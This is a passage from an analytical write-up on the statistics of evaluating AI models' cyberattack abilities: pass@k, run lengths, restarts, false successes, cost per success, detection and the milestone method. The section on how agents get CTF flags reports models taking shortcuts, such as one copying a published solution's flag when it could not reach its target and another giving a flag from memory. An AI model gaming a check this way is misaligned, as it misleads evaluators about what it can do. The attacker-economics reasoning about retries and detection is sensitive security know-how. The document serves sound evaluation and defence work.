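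Pairing the results by task would not show that GPT-5.5 is better than Mythos Preview. At best for GPT-5.5, it had one more success on each of three tasks and the same number on the other 18, and all three tasks would favour the same model by chance a quarter of the time. The 19-point gap between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 is much more likely to be real. It is between 1.3 and 2.9 unpaired standard errors, depending on how the variance splits, and task-by-task results could well show whether it is real.

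Later comparisons had even fewer expert tasks. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) used 70 tasks, eight of them at expert level, with five attempts at each task. It found that GLM-5.2, a model with downloadable weights, performed comparably to Claude Opus 4.6 at all four difficulty levels. With eight tasks, each task is worth 12.5 percentage points, and the standard error on a score near 50% could be as high as 18 points. Two models could therefore look comparable at expert level and still differ considerably.

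## Many short runs or a few long ones

An evaluator with 100 million tokens to spend on one task can make a single run of that length, ten runs of 10 million tokens each, or something in between. Let F(t) be the chance that a run succeeds within its first t tokens. If the evaluator divides a total of B tokens equally among k independent runs, each run gets B/k tokens, and the chance of at least one success is

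1 − (1 − F(B/k))^k

This is the single-task pass@k formula, except that each run's success rate now falls as k rises, because splitting the same budget among more runs makes each one shorter. The best split depends on the shape of F. The table gives the chance of at least one success on three invented tasks, each with a total budget of 100 million tokens.

| Task | 1 run of 100M | 2 runs of 50M | 5 runs of 20M | 10 runs of 10M |
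|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant chance: 10% for every 10M tokens | 65% | 65% | 65% | 65% |
| Early dead end: 20% in the first 10M tokens, nothing after | 20% | 36% | 67% | 89% |
| Minimum length: nothing in the first 30M tokens, then 10% for every 10M | 52% | 34% | 0% | 0% |

If the chance of success per token is constant, many short runs and a few long ones with the same total budget are equally likely to produce a success. Either way, the model gets ten blocks of 10 million tokens, each with a 10% chance of success, and the probability that all ten fail is 0.9^10.

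In the dead-end task, the model settles on a plan that can't work in four runs out of five. If it does this in a single long run, it wastes the remaining 90 million tokens, while ten short runs give it ten chances to pick a better plan.

In the minimum-length task, every run needs 30 million tokens of groundwork before it can succeed, so an evaluator who makes two runs must do the groundwork twice. Runs of 20 million tokens never succeed, even if the evaluator makes thousands of them.

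A general rule follows from writing t for the length of each run, so that k = B/t. The chance that every run fails is then exp(−B r(t)), where

r(t) = −ln(1 − F(t)) / t

The best run length is the one with the highest r(t). It does not depend on the total number of tokens, except that the number of runs must be whole. On a real task, r(t) may well rise while the agent does its groundwork and fall once most of the runs that haven't yet succeeded are stuck. Suppose that in the minimum-length task, runs that haven't succeeded by 50 million tokens never do. Then at least one of two 50-million-token runs succeeds 34% of the time, while a single 100-million-token run succeeds 19% of the time.

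### Restarts in computer science

The same problem arises with Las Vegas algorithms, which always give a correct answer but take a random amount of time to find it. Stopping a slow run and starting again can therefore save time. Luby, Sinclair and Zuckerman worked out in 1993 how to minimise the expected total time. If the distribution of running times is known, the best plan is either to stop every unfinished run after the same fixed time or never to restart.

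They also found a schedule for when the distribution is unknown. Its run lengths, as multiples of some short run, are 1, 1, 2, 1, 1, 2, 4, 1, 1, 2, 1, 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. With a unit of 5 million tokens, the first 15 runs are eight of 5 million, four of 10 million, two of 20 million and one of 40 million, so each length gets 40 million tokens in total. According to *Runtime Distributions and Criteria for Restarts* (2017), the schedule's expected time exceeds that of the best plan only by a logarithmic factor, which roughly reflects having to try several lengths without knowing the right one. *Black-box Acceleration of Las Vegas Algorithms and Algorithmic Reverse Jensen's Inequalities* (2023) notes that this factor can make the schedule slower than not restarting at all, for instance when the algorithm always takes the same time.

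The benefit of restarts can vary a lot even within one kind of problem. *The Potential of Restarts for ProbSAT* (2019) tested them on a program that searches for true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula. On one formula, the program found a solution in 72 of 100 attempts with restarts at fixed intervals, 47 with Luby's schedule and 28 without restarts. But over the whole test set, fixed-interval restarts made the program only 1.06 times as fast on average, and 1.22 times as fast on the 33 slowest formulas.

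### Reading the curve off long runs

Evaluators can estimate F from one set of long runs, without separate runs at every length. They note how many tokens each run had used when it succeeded, then calculate the share that had succeeded by t. Ten runs of 50 million tokens also show roughly what ten runs of 5 million would have achieved, but short runs can't show what longer ones would do.

METR, a non-profit that measures AI capabilities, points out that this works only if the agent behaves the same way whatever its budget. People plan differently when they have a week for a job than when they have a day, and an agent that knows its budget may too. METR says it is unclear how large this effect is.

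*Beyond Success Rate* (2026) applied the method to spending limits. It replayed finished Cybench runs and counted a run as failed once its cost passed $0.80. Larger budgets raised success rates by very different amounts across models. DeepSeek v4 Pro's score hardly changed because its original runs already had a low spending limit, so the replay had little to cut off.

With only a few runs, these estimates are too rough to use for choosing a split. If one of ten runs has succeeded by 5 million tokens, the exact interval for F at that length is 0.3% to 45%. The chance of a success in ten runs of 5 million tokens could then be anywhere from about 3% to almost 100%.

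### Cyber tasks with a minimum length

The Last Ones, AISI's 32-step range, looks like a minimum-length task. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that no tested model could complete the range on a budget below 30 million tokens. Ten runs of 10 million tokens would therefore have produced no completed attack, though the later checkpoint of Claude Mythos Preview completed the range in six of its ten much longer runs. The 30 million figure is based on few completed runs, so it may fall as AISI sees more of them or tests more efficient models.

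Partial progress starts much earlier. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations* describes an AISI chart of steps completed against tokens, up to 100 million tokens. Older models such as GPT-4o level off early, while the newest climb steeply after the first million. An evaluator who split the budget into short runs would see the model repeatedly complete the opening steps and might conclude that it could go no further.

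*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* examined five models on the cyber range The Last Ones, with a limit of 100 million tokens, and ten models on 71 CTF tasks, with a limit of 50 million. On the range, three of the five models were still improving at the limit. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had stopped improving, apparently because it lacked the ability to go further, and Mythos Preview had levelled off after completing most of the steps. On the CTF tasks, all ten models were still improving at the limit.

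The test for "still improving" is easy to pass. The score must rise by at least 0.3 percentage points over the last doubling of tokens, which is a rate of one point per tenfold increase. With five runs of 32 steps each, one extra step in one run is enough, as are two late successes among the 355 runs on the CTF suite. The result shows that the curves had not gone flat, but not that a larger budget would add much.

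Longer tasks need longer runs. For 78 CTF tasks and 211 software tasks, AISI compared the time a skilled human needs with the fewest tokens any agent had used to solve the task. It found that an agent needs roughly thousands of tokens for a one-minute task, millions for an hour-long task, and billions for a week-long task. These round numbers can't be taken literally, because AISI also describes the relationship as a power law with an exponent of 0.7 to 1.0, which would mean an hour-long task needs only 18 to 60 times as many tokens as a one-minute task. A limit on run length therefore rules out the longest tasks first. When AISI raised the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens, one recent model's 80% time horizon (the human time needed for tasks it solves 80% of the time) rose from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours.

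### Why a suite's curve can't settle the question

In AISI's data, each doubling of the token budget adds about the same number of points to the average success rate, so returns per token shrink as runs get longer. We can't tell from an average over tasks whether restarts would help, so these shrinking returns aren't enough reason to prefer many short runs.

Suppose a model scores 40% on a suite with 5 million tokens per run and 60% with 50 million. If every task has a 40% chance of being solved in a 5-million-token run, ten such runs will solve about 99% of the tasks. But the same scores could come from a model that always solves 40% of the tasks within 5 million tokens, always solves another 20% only when given 50 million, and never solves the rest. Ten short runs would then still solve only 40% of the tasks, while a single long run would solve 60%. To choose between short and long runs,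 evaluators need to know how the success rate on each task changes with the token budget.

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* compared one run that used the whole token limit with ten runs that each used a tenth of it, but only on benchmarks outside security.

| Benchmark | Total tokens | One run | Ten runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench (medical questions) | 10M | 50.1% | 78.4% |
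| Humanity's Last Exam (academic questions) | 5M | 41.7% | 60.6% |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 10M | 65.7% | 72.0% |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 10M | 62.5% | 65.3% |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software problems) | 30M | 67.3% | 70.1% |

Splitting helped most on the two question sets, where the model has no tools and doesn't need a long run. On the other three, ten runs overtook one only when the total was close to the limit. The FrontierMath gain is also tiny, since 2.8 points on 12 tasks is about a third of a task.

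Newer models gained less from splitting a long run into several short ones, and three of them did better on FrontierMath with one long run. CTF tasks are more like TerminalBench tasks than like exam questions, so splitting would probably help modestly on shorter CTF tasks and hurt performance on cyber ranges.

### What eight GPU-hours can buy

Wei and colleagues compared repeated runs with four other ways to spend a small computing budget on hacking. The budget was eight hours on an H100, a data-centre chip, at a cost of less than $36. Their Qwen agent solved 58% of the 36 InterCode test tasks in a single run of 20 rounds.

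The eight-hour budget allowed up to 33 runs of 20 rounds (660 rounds in total) or five runs of 50 (250 in total). Short runs allowed more rounds partly because an attacker can skip tasks already solved, so later runs use less of the budget. Later rounds within a run probably also use more of it, because the model has a longer history to process. Alternatively, the budget allowed 15 attempts in which the model rewrote its instructions after each failure. The other options were to train the model on its own successes, which took 7.1 hours, or to have it redesign its scaffold.

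Longer runs helped only a little. Raising the limit from 10 rounds to 30 reduced the average number of unsolved tasks from 18.7 to 15.1, and gains stopped at 40 rounds. Two runs of 20 rounds left 11.5 tasks unsolved. Many long runs got stuck. In one with a limit of 60 rounds, the agent repeated itself from round 5 to the end. On the harder New York University suite, tripling the rounds reduced the unsolved tasks from 194.9 to 193.2 out of 200. Fewer runs hit the round limit, but the number that failed because the scaffold couldn't parse the model's output rose from 14 to 61.

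AISI found large gains from longer runs, but with much newer models and a scaffold that summarises the history to make room for new work. The agent in Wei and colleagues' study was an older open model that lost track of what it was doing after a few dozen rounds. A run length that suits one model can therefore be wrong for its successor on the same task.

The results for fresh runs and rewritten instructions were closer than Wei and colleagues' conclusions suggest. The table shows the average number of tasks, out of 36, that remained unsolved.

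| Attempts | Fresh runs | Rewritten instructions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.1 | 16.2 |
| 2 | 11.5 | 11.2 |
| 5 | 8.9 | 8.0 |
| 10 | 7.0 | 6.7 |

Both methods reach about 81% after ten attempts. Wei and colleagues report a gain of more than 40% over the baseline within the full budget, and they judged rewriting the most dangerous of the five options. But the first attempt follows the same procedure in both columns, since there is no failure to learn from yet, and the results already differ by 1.1 tasks. That gap is larger than any lead rewriting later gains. Rewriting did catch up from a worse start, which counts in its favour, but the budget also allows twice as many fresh runs.

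Repeated runs require an environment that the attacker can reset or copy. Where failed logins lock the account, Wei and colleagues counted only the first attempt, so the attacker has to improve the agent beforehand. Redesigning the scaffold cut the unsolved tasks in a single run from 16.2 to 13.2 and eliminated the parsing failures. The paper's plots show a test-set gain from five epochs of training, but its failure counts list 16.8 unsolved tasks after training, slightly more than before.

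### When runs share their failures

The formula for k runs assumes independent runs with a fixed success rate. Rewritten instructions break this assumption, so neither the formula nor the subset estimate of pass@k works. Wei and colleagues instead recorded whether any of the first k attempts had succeeded. With this method, ten sequences of ten attempts take 100 runs but provide only ten observations of pass@10. A wrong conclusion in the notes from the first attempt may also mislead all the later ones.

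An infrastructure fault can make many runs fail together. If a server goes down for an afternoon, 50 parallel runs that need it may amount to one unlucky observation. Some faults are permanent. Wei and colleagues removed ten of the 100 InterCode tasks because no agent of this kind could solve them. Seven relied on servers that had closed or had network problems, two hid the flag in an image, and one lacked a file. More runs on these tasks would only have added failures unrelated to the model's ability.

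Lowering the temperature changes the runs' success rate but leaves them independent. Suppose a run's outcome depends on one early token, which commits the model to one of two plans. At temperature 1, the model picks plan A 70% of the time and plan B 30% of the time. A temperature of T raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales them to sum to 1, so at 0.2 the model picks plan B only 1.4% of the time. If plan B always works and plan A never does, the chance of at least one success in ten runs falls from 97% to 13%.

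If only plan A works, the same change raises the success rate of a single run from 70% to 98.6%. On a suite with equal numbers of both kinds of task, pass@1 stays at 50% while pass@10 falls from 99% to 57%. Repeated runs at a low temperature therefore mostly repeat the model's most likely plan. Wei and colleagues used a temperature of 0.6.

### One scaffold or ten

A poor scaffold also leaves the runs independent but changes their success rate, so treating the rate on that scaffold as the model's ability is a mistake. Suppose one scaffold in five suits a task, and the model succeeds in 10% of runs on a suitable scaffold and never on the others. If all 300 runs use an unsuitable scaffold, none will succeed, even though the model's average rate over scaffolds is 2% and 300 independent runs at that rate would almost certainly include a success.

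If the evaluator makes all 300 runs on one scaffold chosen at random, the chance of seeing a success is 20%, because the scaffold is unsuitable four times out of five. With 30 runs on each of ten scaffolds, the chance is 88%, because at least one of the ten is probably suitable and a suitable scaffold nearly always produces a success within 30 runs.

The design effect leads to the same conclusion for the average rate. In this example, the correlation between runs on the same scaffold is about 0.08. At that correlation, 300 runs on one scaffold give only as much information about the average as 12 runs on 12 different scaffolds. Thirty runs on each of ten scaffolds give as much as about 89 runs, each on a different scaffold.

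Spreading the runs across scaffolds means less is learned about each one, since 30 failures on a scaffold rule out only success rates above about 10%, compared with 1% after 300. That loss of precision is worth accepting when the claim is about what an attacker could do with the model, because an attacker can choose the scaffold.

Recording the scaffold and date of each run lets evaluators check for shared failures. If every batch had the same success rate, the probability that 12 successes in 300 runs would all come from two of ten equal batches is below one in five million, so chance would be a very poor explanation for such a result. The check can't reveal a fault that all the batches share. If all ten scaffolds use the same container and it lacks a tool the task requires, every run will fail, just as it would if the model lacked the skill.

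## When one success in many attempts matters

If a model solves a task in 2 of 300 runs, its estimated pass@300 on that task is 100% and its pass@1 is below 1%. Pass@300 is the better guide to the danger only if someone using the model can tell the two successes from the failures, pay for all 300 runs, and keep going after each failure without anyone stopping them.

### Telling a success from a failure

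In a CTF task, a string match picks out the two good runs with no extra effort. A crash can identify successful runs in much the same way when the task is to trigger a memory error, in which a program reads or writes memory it shouldn't. Developers can build the program with a sanitizer, a tool that halts it when such an error occurs. Yan notes in *Patterns for Building Cybersecurity Evals* that most security benchmarks grade the outcome rather than the method, using a sanitizer crash for memory errors and a hidden flag for unauthorised code execution.

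In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) write that sanitizers perfectly separate real memory errors from ones the model made up. Anthropic sent Mozilla 112 Firefox bugs that Claude Opus 4.6 had found, and all were real. With a sanitizer to check the results, an attacker can run a model a thousand times and look only at the runs that ended in a crash.

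A crash proves that a flaw exists, but not that an attacker can use it. Mythos Preview found a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg that Carlini and colleagues think would be hard to turn into a working attack. To sort such findings, they had the model review each report again and paid outside experts to check the most serious ones. The experts gave exactly the same severity rating as the model in 89% of 198 reports.

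Many flaws don't cause a crash. If a program shows one customer another customer's records, for example, the model may have only a written argument that the program is flawed, and somebody has to judge whether the argument is right.

### How false successes build up

Suppose a check wrongly accepts 0.5% of failed runs. If a model can't do a task at all, the chance of at least one false success is 1 − 0.995^100, or 39%, in 100 runs, and 99% in 1,000 runs. On a suite of such tasks, the model would get a pass@1 of 0.5% and a pass@100 of 39%.

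Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, worked out what this does to someone who makes N runs and acts on one of those the check accepts, chosen at random. Let f be the chance that the check accepts a failed run, and τ the chance that it accepts a successful one. A run is both successful and accepted with probability a = τp. The check accepts a run of either kind with probability s = a + f(1 − p). The chance that the chosen run is a real success is then

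(a/s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N)

The first factor is the share of accepted runs that are real successes, which does not depend on N. The second is the chance that the check accepts at least one run, which approaches 1 as N grows. The table uses a success rate of 1%, a false-success rate of 0.5% and a check that never rejects a real success.

| Runs | At least one real success | At least one accepted run | Chosen run is a real success |
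|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 14% | 9% |
| 100 | 63% | 78% | 52% |
| 300 | 95% | 99% | 66% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 100% | 67% |

An evaluator who trusts the check would report the figures in the third column. A user who acts on one accepted run will be wrong at least a third of the time, however many runs they make. If the model's success rate were 0.1% instead of 1%, the last column would never rise above 17%, so the same faulty check does the most harm on the hardest tasks.

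Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured the problem on short Python exercises. They accepted a solution if it passed the exercise's original tests, and judged it correct if it passed a much larger set. Weaker models produced more false successes, meaning solutions that were accepted but incorrect. For some of these models, even the accepted solutions were correct less often than GPT-4o's first attempts, so they could not have matched GPT-4o however many attempts they made.

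False successes also became more common as the number of attempts grew. The models solved the easy exercises within a few attempts, and accepted solutions to the remaining hard ones were more likely to be wrong. When Stroebl and colleagues set the harm of a wrong solution at four times the benefit of a right one, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models, even with the cost of computing set to zero.

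These were coding exercises, and the limit applies to someone who must commit to one accepted answer. An attacker who can try every accepted candidate on a private copy of the target can discard the false ones, so false successes take time to test but don't limit what the attacker can achieve.

Having several AI models review each result helps less than it seems to, because they can accept the same wrong answers. Iyengar found that a third of the wrong answers to a set of mathematics problems were each accepted by at least six of eight AI judges, and in such cases a majority vote tends to confirm the mistake. Voting makes accepted answers less reliable if it increases false acceptances by a larger factor than correct ones. This happened on the mathematics problems but not on a set of science questions.

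### Correct flags without the attack

Flag matching almost never accepts a wrong flag, but a model can find the right flag without carrying out the attack. *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (Milner, Shao and colleagues, 2026) introduced CTF-Abacus, a method for tracing where each flag came from. In the study, six recent models made 1,435 attempts at 240 challenges from four public suites, including Cybench and InterCode.

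For each run, the method finds the first action that exploits the target and the first place the flag appears. If the target reveals the flag after the exploit, the run counts as an executed attack. AI judges labelled the steps, and people decided the cases in which the flag first appeared in the model's own reasoning. The attempts produced 1,056 correct flags.

| How the model got the flag | Flags | Share |
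|---|---|---|
| Executed attack | 770 | 72.9% |
| Worked out by reasoning, as a person confirmed | 115 | 10.9% |
| Read from the target without a demonstrated attack | 151 | 14.3% |
| Recalled from training or looked up | 17 | 1.6% |
| Guessed, leaked or unclear | 3 | 0.3% |

In one Cybench run, Claude Opus 4.8 couldn't reach the server it was supposed to attack, so it found the organisers' published solution on GitHub and copied the flag. In an InterCode run, DeepSeek V4 Pro couldn't download the file it needed. It called the challenge "well-known" and gave the flag from memory.

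The last three rows, which Milner and colleagues call unsupported, make up 16.2% of all flags. The share was 8.6% on CTFTiny, a small suite, and 31.0% on Cybench. Counting only executed attacks lowered the models' scores by 17.4% to 22.6% and changed their ranking. That criterion is rather strict because it also excludes the 115 flags that the models worked out by legitimate reasoning.

Flags obtained without an attack are harder to interpret. On an easy challenge, finding a flag in plain view may be all the puzzle requires, and Milner and colleagues accept that even a human reviewer can't always tell an exploit from a shortcut. When security researchers re-judged a sample of 92 cases, they agreed with the method on 93.5% of the genuine attacks and 86.7% of the flags obtained without one.

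About 1.2% of attempts produced a flag that was recalled or looked up. If every task had that rate, 12 attempts would produce at least one such flag on 13% of tasks. These flags are probably concentrated on challenges with well-known solutions, so they would appear on fewer tasks but often on some of them. If only one run in 16 captured a flag, an evaluator should read that run before counting it.

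A flag obtained by an unexpected route can also reflect a real ability. ExploitGym gives models 898 known flaws to exploit. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Mythos Preview captured 226 flags, 157 of them through the intended flaw. The other 69 are failures if the evaluator wants to know whether the model can exploit a particular flaw, but a different flaw would serve an attacker just as well.

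### What a success costs

Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead* argues that if a model can carry out an attack alone, even rarely, the cost of retrying may be the only barrier left. Irregular therefore proposes reporting the expected cost per success, which evaluators estimate by dividing the total cost of all runs by the number of successful runs.

If every run costs the same amount, c, the expected cost per success is c/p, because it takes an average of 1/p runs to get one success. If failed runs cost a different amount, it is

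cost of a successful run + (1 − p)/p × cost of a failed run

A 2% success rate means an average of 49 failures per success. If a success costs $5 and a failure costs $20, the expected cost per success is $985. Irregular reports that GPT-6 Astra's successful runs were much cheaper than those of GPT-5.6 Sol, assuming equal prices per token, but that comparison excludes the cost of failed runs.

For GPT-5.2, OpenAI published Irregular's figures for three kinds of challenge, based on GPT-5's prices.

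| Kind of challenge | Average success rate | Average cost per success |
|---|---|---|
| Finding and exploiting flaws | 83% | $10.80 |
| Simulated network attacks | 100% | $3.70 |
| Evading detection | 73% | $12.90 |

These prices would deter nobody. But the averages cover only challenges the model solved, since a challenge with no successes has no cost per success. This can make a better model look more expensive. Suppose an older model solves only an easy challenge, at $5 per success, so its average is $5. A newer model that solves the same challenge at $4 per success and a hard one at $40 has an average of $22.

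The estimate is also very unstable when successes are rare. Suppose an evaluator makes 100 runs at $10 each. The ranges below come from the exact 95% intervals for the success rate.

| Successes in 100 runs | Estimated cost per success | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | undefined | $280 or more |
| 1 | $1,000 | $180 to $40,000 |
| 2 | $500 | $140 to $4,100 |
| 10 | $100 | $57 to $200 |

If the true success rate is 1%, the true cost per success is $1,000. An evaluation of this size would produce no successes 37% of the time, one success 37% of the time and two successes 18% of the time. Repeating the test could easily halve or double the published figure, or produce no successes from which to calculate one.

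The cost per success is an average, even when evaluators know it precisely. At a low success rate, an attacker who spends that amount has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once, and would have to spend about three times as much for a 95% chance.

Whether a rare success is worth paying for depends on its value to the attacker. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy cost $168. If breaking into a similar network were worth $100,000, an attacker would recover the model costs on average at any success rate above about 0.17%.

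### Two searches for unknown flaws

In 2025, the security researcher Sean Heelan tested OpenAI's o3 on ksmbd, a part of the Linux kernel that shares files over a network (*How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899*). He had already found a flaw there. He gave o3 the relevant 3,300 lines of code 100 times, with no tools, so the model could only read the code and write a report.

Eight of o3's runs found the flaw, 66 concluded there was no bug, and 28 made false reports. Only 22% of the 36 bug reports were correct. (The run counts add up to 102, which Heelan does not explain.) Claude 3.7 Sonnet found the flaw in three of 100 runs and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in none. Heelan concluded that o3 was two to three times as good as Claude 3.7 Sonnet on this test, but two equally good models would differ by at least that much about a fifth of the time.

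He then gave o3 about 12,000 lines of code, again 100 times, and it found the known flaw only once. While reading the other reports, he noticed one that described a similar, real flaw he hadn't known about. He put the ratio of signal to noise at about 1 to 50.

Even a very low success rate was useful here because Heelan knew the code well enough to recognise the right report. If each false report takes half an hour to dismiss, 50 of them take 25 hours of an expert's time. A less skilled attacker could have made the same 100 runs and not known which report to believe.

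Carlini and colleagues searched the operating system OpenBSD with about a thousand runs of Mythos Preview, for a total of under $20,000. The most serious result was a 27-year-old flaw that lets an attacker crash a machine over the network. The run that found it cost under $50, but they point out that this figure "only makes sense with full hindsight", since nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed.

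The cost per success depends heavily on which findings count. If that flaw is the only success, it cost as much as the whole search, up to $20,000. But the search also produced several dozen other findings. If all of them count and there were 40 in total, each cost at most $500.

Carlini and colleagues told each agent to focus on a different file, starting with those most likely to contain flaws, so the thousand runs were not repeated attempts at the same task. Perhaps only a few runs examined the code containing this flaw, and the model's success rate in those runs may have been much higher than the overall rate of one in a thousand.

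### When a failure can end the attack

Both searches used code that the researchers could examine in private, so a failed run cost only money. On a live network, a failed attempt may also alert a defender.

Suppose an attacker keeps trying until they either succeed or get caught. Each attempt succeeds with probability p, and a failed attempt leads to detection with probability d. An undetected failure changes nothing, so the attacker simply tries again. The outcome depends only on which comes first, a success or a detected failure:

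chance of eventual success = p / (p + (1 − p)d)

If each attempt has a 5% chance of success and each failed attempt has a 10% chance of being detected, an attacker who keeps trying until detected has a 0.05/(0.05 + 0.095), or 34%, chance of succeeding. Without detection, the attacker would almost certainly succeed eventually.

| Success rate per attempt | No detection | d = 1% | d = 10% | d = 50% | d = 100% |
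|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100% | 50% | 9% | 2% | 1% |
| 5% | 100% | 84% | 34% | 10% | 5% |
| 50% | 100% | 99% | 91% | 67% | 50% |

With no detection, the result is pass@k for an unlimited number of attempts, and if defenders catch every failure, it is pass@1. Between these extremes, detection lowers an unreliable model's chance of success far more than a reliable one's. At d = 10%, a model with a 50% success rate per attempt will usually succeed before it is caught, while one with a 1% rate will be caught first over 90% of the time.

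An attack in the 5% example lasts about seven attempts on average. With a limit of 12 attempts, the chance of success is 29%, compared with a pass@12 of 46%. The formula assumes that d stays constant, but defenders may notice repeated failures more easily than a single one, which would lower the chance further. But detection may end the attack on only one target. An attacker with 100 similar targets would still get into about 34, unless the first target to detect the attack warned the rest.

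OpenAI uses pass@1 on CVE-Bench because its experts considered the benchmark's vulnerabilities fairly straightforward, and it wanted to measure how consistently a model could find them. It said consistency affects the cost of finding vulnerabilities and may help a model evade defences that detect large numbers of attempts. This reasoning fits the test set-up, because the model had no source code and had to probe each web application remotely.

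Pass@1 only partly measures consistency, because it averages over flaws, some of which a model may always find and others never. Pass^k would measure consistency more directly.

OpenAI's range tests used a much more lenient rule that counted one success in 16 trials as a pass, even though failed attempts on a real company network could expose the attacker. OpenAI acknowledged that the ranges had no defences or monitoring that might disrupt the model. The lenient rule is reasonable for ruling out a dangerous ability, since a model that fails all 16 trials without defenders would probably do no better with defenders present. But a pass doesn't show that the model could break into a monitored network.

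### Which k for which attacker

The argument for a large k is that a capable attacker will not stop after one failure. Runs are cheap, and an attacker can do many in parallel and needs only one flaw. Reporting only pass@1 would give a low score to a model that could reliably find a flaw within a few hundred private runs.

The argument for pass@1 is that many attackers can't use a rare success. Some can't recognise it, and others would get caught first. Pass@k at a large k can also make a model that rarely succeeds look as dangerous as one that succeeds every time, though only the reliable model would let an attacker hit many targets quickly and quietly.

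The two arguments can apply to different stages of the same attack. Cheng and colleagues note that an attacker may get only one chance to use an exploit, so its stability matters. For one flaw in Chrome's JavaScript engine, Mythos Preview wrote an exploit that worked almost every time, while the publicly known ones worked only some of the time. An attacker can run a model hundreds of times in private to develop such an exploit, then use it once.

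Suppose a model produces a working exploit in 2% of runs, and the exploit succeeds on first use 60% of the time. After 200 private runs, the attacker has a 98% chance of having an exploit and a 59% chance of getting in on the first try. Pass@200 is the right score for producing the exploit, but success in using it depends on its reliability, so neither pass@1 (2%) nor pass@200 (98%) describes the whole attack.

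| Attacker | What limits the attempts | Suitable score |
|---|---|---|
| Searches code in private and can test the results | Money and computing time | pass@k, with k set by the budget |
| Searches code in private but must read every report | Expert time | pass@k, together with the number of false reports |
| Attacks one monitored network | Detection | Eventual success at a stated d |
| Gets one chance at each target | Number of targets | pass@1 |

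Smart contracts, programs that hold and move cryptocurrency, are an especially clear case for a larger k. An attacker can simulate the theft on their own computer, see how much it would bring in, and send only an attack that works. Cheng and colleagues gave each model eight attempts at each of 12 contracts that attackers had exploited in 2026, and counted the best result. In simulation, only Mythos Preview exploited all 12, which were worth $35 million.

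A large k can also give early warning of an ability that isn't yet practical to use. Carlini and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 try to turn known Firefox flaws into working exploits, and it succeeded only twice in several hundred attempts. Ten runs would most likely have shown no successes. When they repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, it succeeded 181 times. The two successes may not have made Opus 4.6 much use to an attacker, but they showed that a model one generation before Mythos Preview could already sometimes do the task.

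## Estimating rare successes without very large samples

Detecting or ruling out a 1% success rate on a single task takes about 300 runs, and measuring that rate takes thousands. Evaluators who can't do that many runs can change what they sample, for instance by starting runs partway through the task, or they can take a small ordinary sample and extrapolate from it with a statistical model. Both approaches save runs by relying on extra assumptions, which may not hold for the task.

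### Multiplying the success rates of steps

Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed the milestone method in 2024 for tasks that an agent almost never finishes. The evaluator cuts the task into steps that the agent must complete in order. For the first step, the agent starts from scratch. For each later step, it starts from a point where the earlier steps are already complete, and the evaluator records how often it completes the next one. The estimated success rate for the whole task is the product of the step rates:

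p = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

Suppose a task has five steps and the agent completes each step 30% of the time. The overall success rate is then 0.3^5, or 0.24%. With 100 samples of each step, the squared relative error of one step's rate is 0.7/(0.3 × 100) = 0.023. When rates are multiplied, their squared relative errors roughly add, so the relative standard error of the overall estimate is √(5 × 0.023), or about 34%.

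Making 500 full runs instead would give a relative standard error of 91%, with about a 30% chance that every run would fail. Nearly all the full runs end at an early step. On average, only four of the 500 reach the last step, while the milestone method tests that step 100 times. Matching the milestone method's precision would take about 3,500 full runs.

This comparison favors full runs, because a single-step sample is shorter than a full run. If failed runs continue until they exhaust their token budget, 500 single-step samples use about as many tokens as 100 full runs, which would give an estimate with a relative standard error of about 200%.

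Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*, proved that N samples of every step never give a higher variance than N full runs. Their proof uses the approximation that squared relative errors add up, but the result also holds exactly if the step estimates are independent. Write aᵢ for 1/pᵢ − 1. The squared relative error of the milestone estimate is

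(1 + a₁/N)(1 + a₂/N)…(1 + aₙ/N) − 1

and that of N full runs is

((1 + a₁)(1 + a₂)…(1 + aₙ) − 1) / N

Both expressions expand into sums of the same products of the aᵢ. A product of j of the aᵢ is divided by N^j in the first and by N in the second, so the first can't be larger.

The method can also produce very low upper limits. If the agent fails one particular step in all 100 samples, the rule of three puts its success rate on that step below about 3%. If it completes each of the other four steps 30% of the time, the limit for the whole task is 0.03 × 0.3^4, or about 0.02%. Testing the whole task directly would take about 12,000 runs, all of them failures, to support the same limit. But the limit holds only if the agent has to go through that step. If it finishes the task by another route in 1% of runs, the true success rate is about 40 times the limit.

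### When the agent takes another route

Højmark and colleagues tested the milestone method on ten tasks where they could also measure the success rate directly. The tasks involved Python scripts, terminal commands and logic puzzles, several adapted from GAIA, a benchmark for general AI assistants. GPT-4o attempted six of the tasks and GPT-3.5 attempted the other four. The researchers ran each task in full 100 times and sampled each step 100 times, starting each step after the first from one of the agent's own successful attempts at the previous step.

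The full runs were graded in two ways. Under strict grading, a run succeeded only if the agent submitted the right value at every step, in order. Under outcome grading, it succeeded if the final answer was right. The last column of the table gives results for expert best-of-N, in which a person helps the agent.

| Task | Outcome grading | Strict grading | Milestone estimate | Expert best-of-N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
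| Agent script | 3% | 1% | 0.1% | 0.8% |
| Debugging program | 40% | 30% | 36% | 5.0% |
| Marathon pace | 25% | 20% | 18% | 0.0% |
| Collatz sequence | 76% | 72% | 67% | 13.8% |
| Secret Santa | 48% | 38% | 32% | 1.7% |
| Scavenger hunt | 79% | 46% | 39% | 0.4% |
| Food sales | 95% | 73% | 77% | 5.5% |
| Fibonacci square | 29% | 27% | 25% | 1.7% |
| Freon volume | 91% | 58% | 56% | 0.2% |
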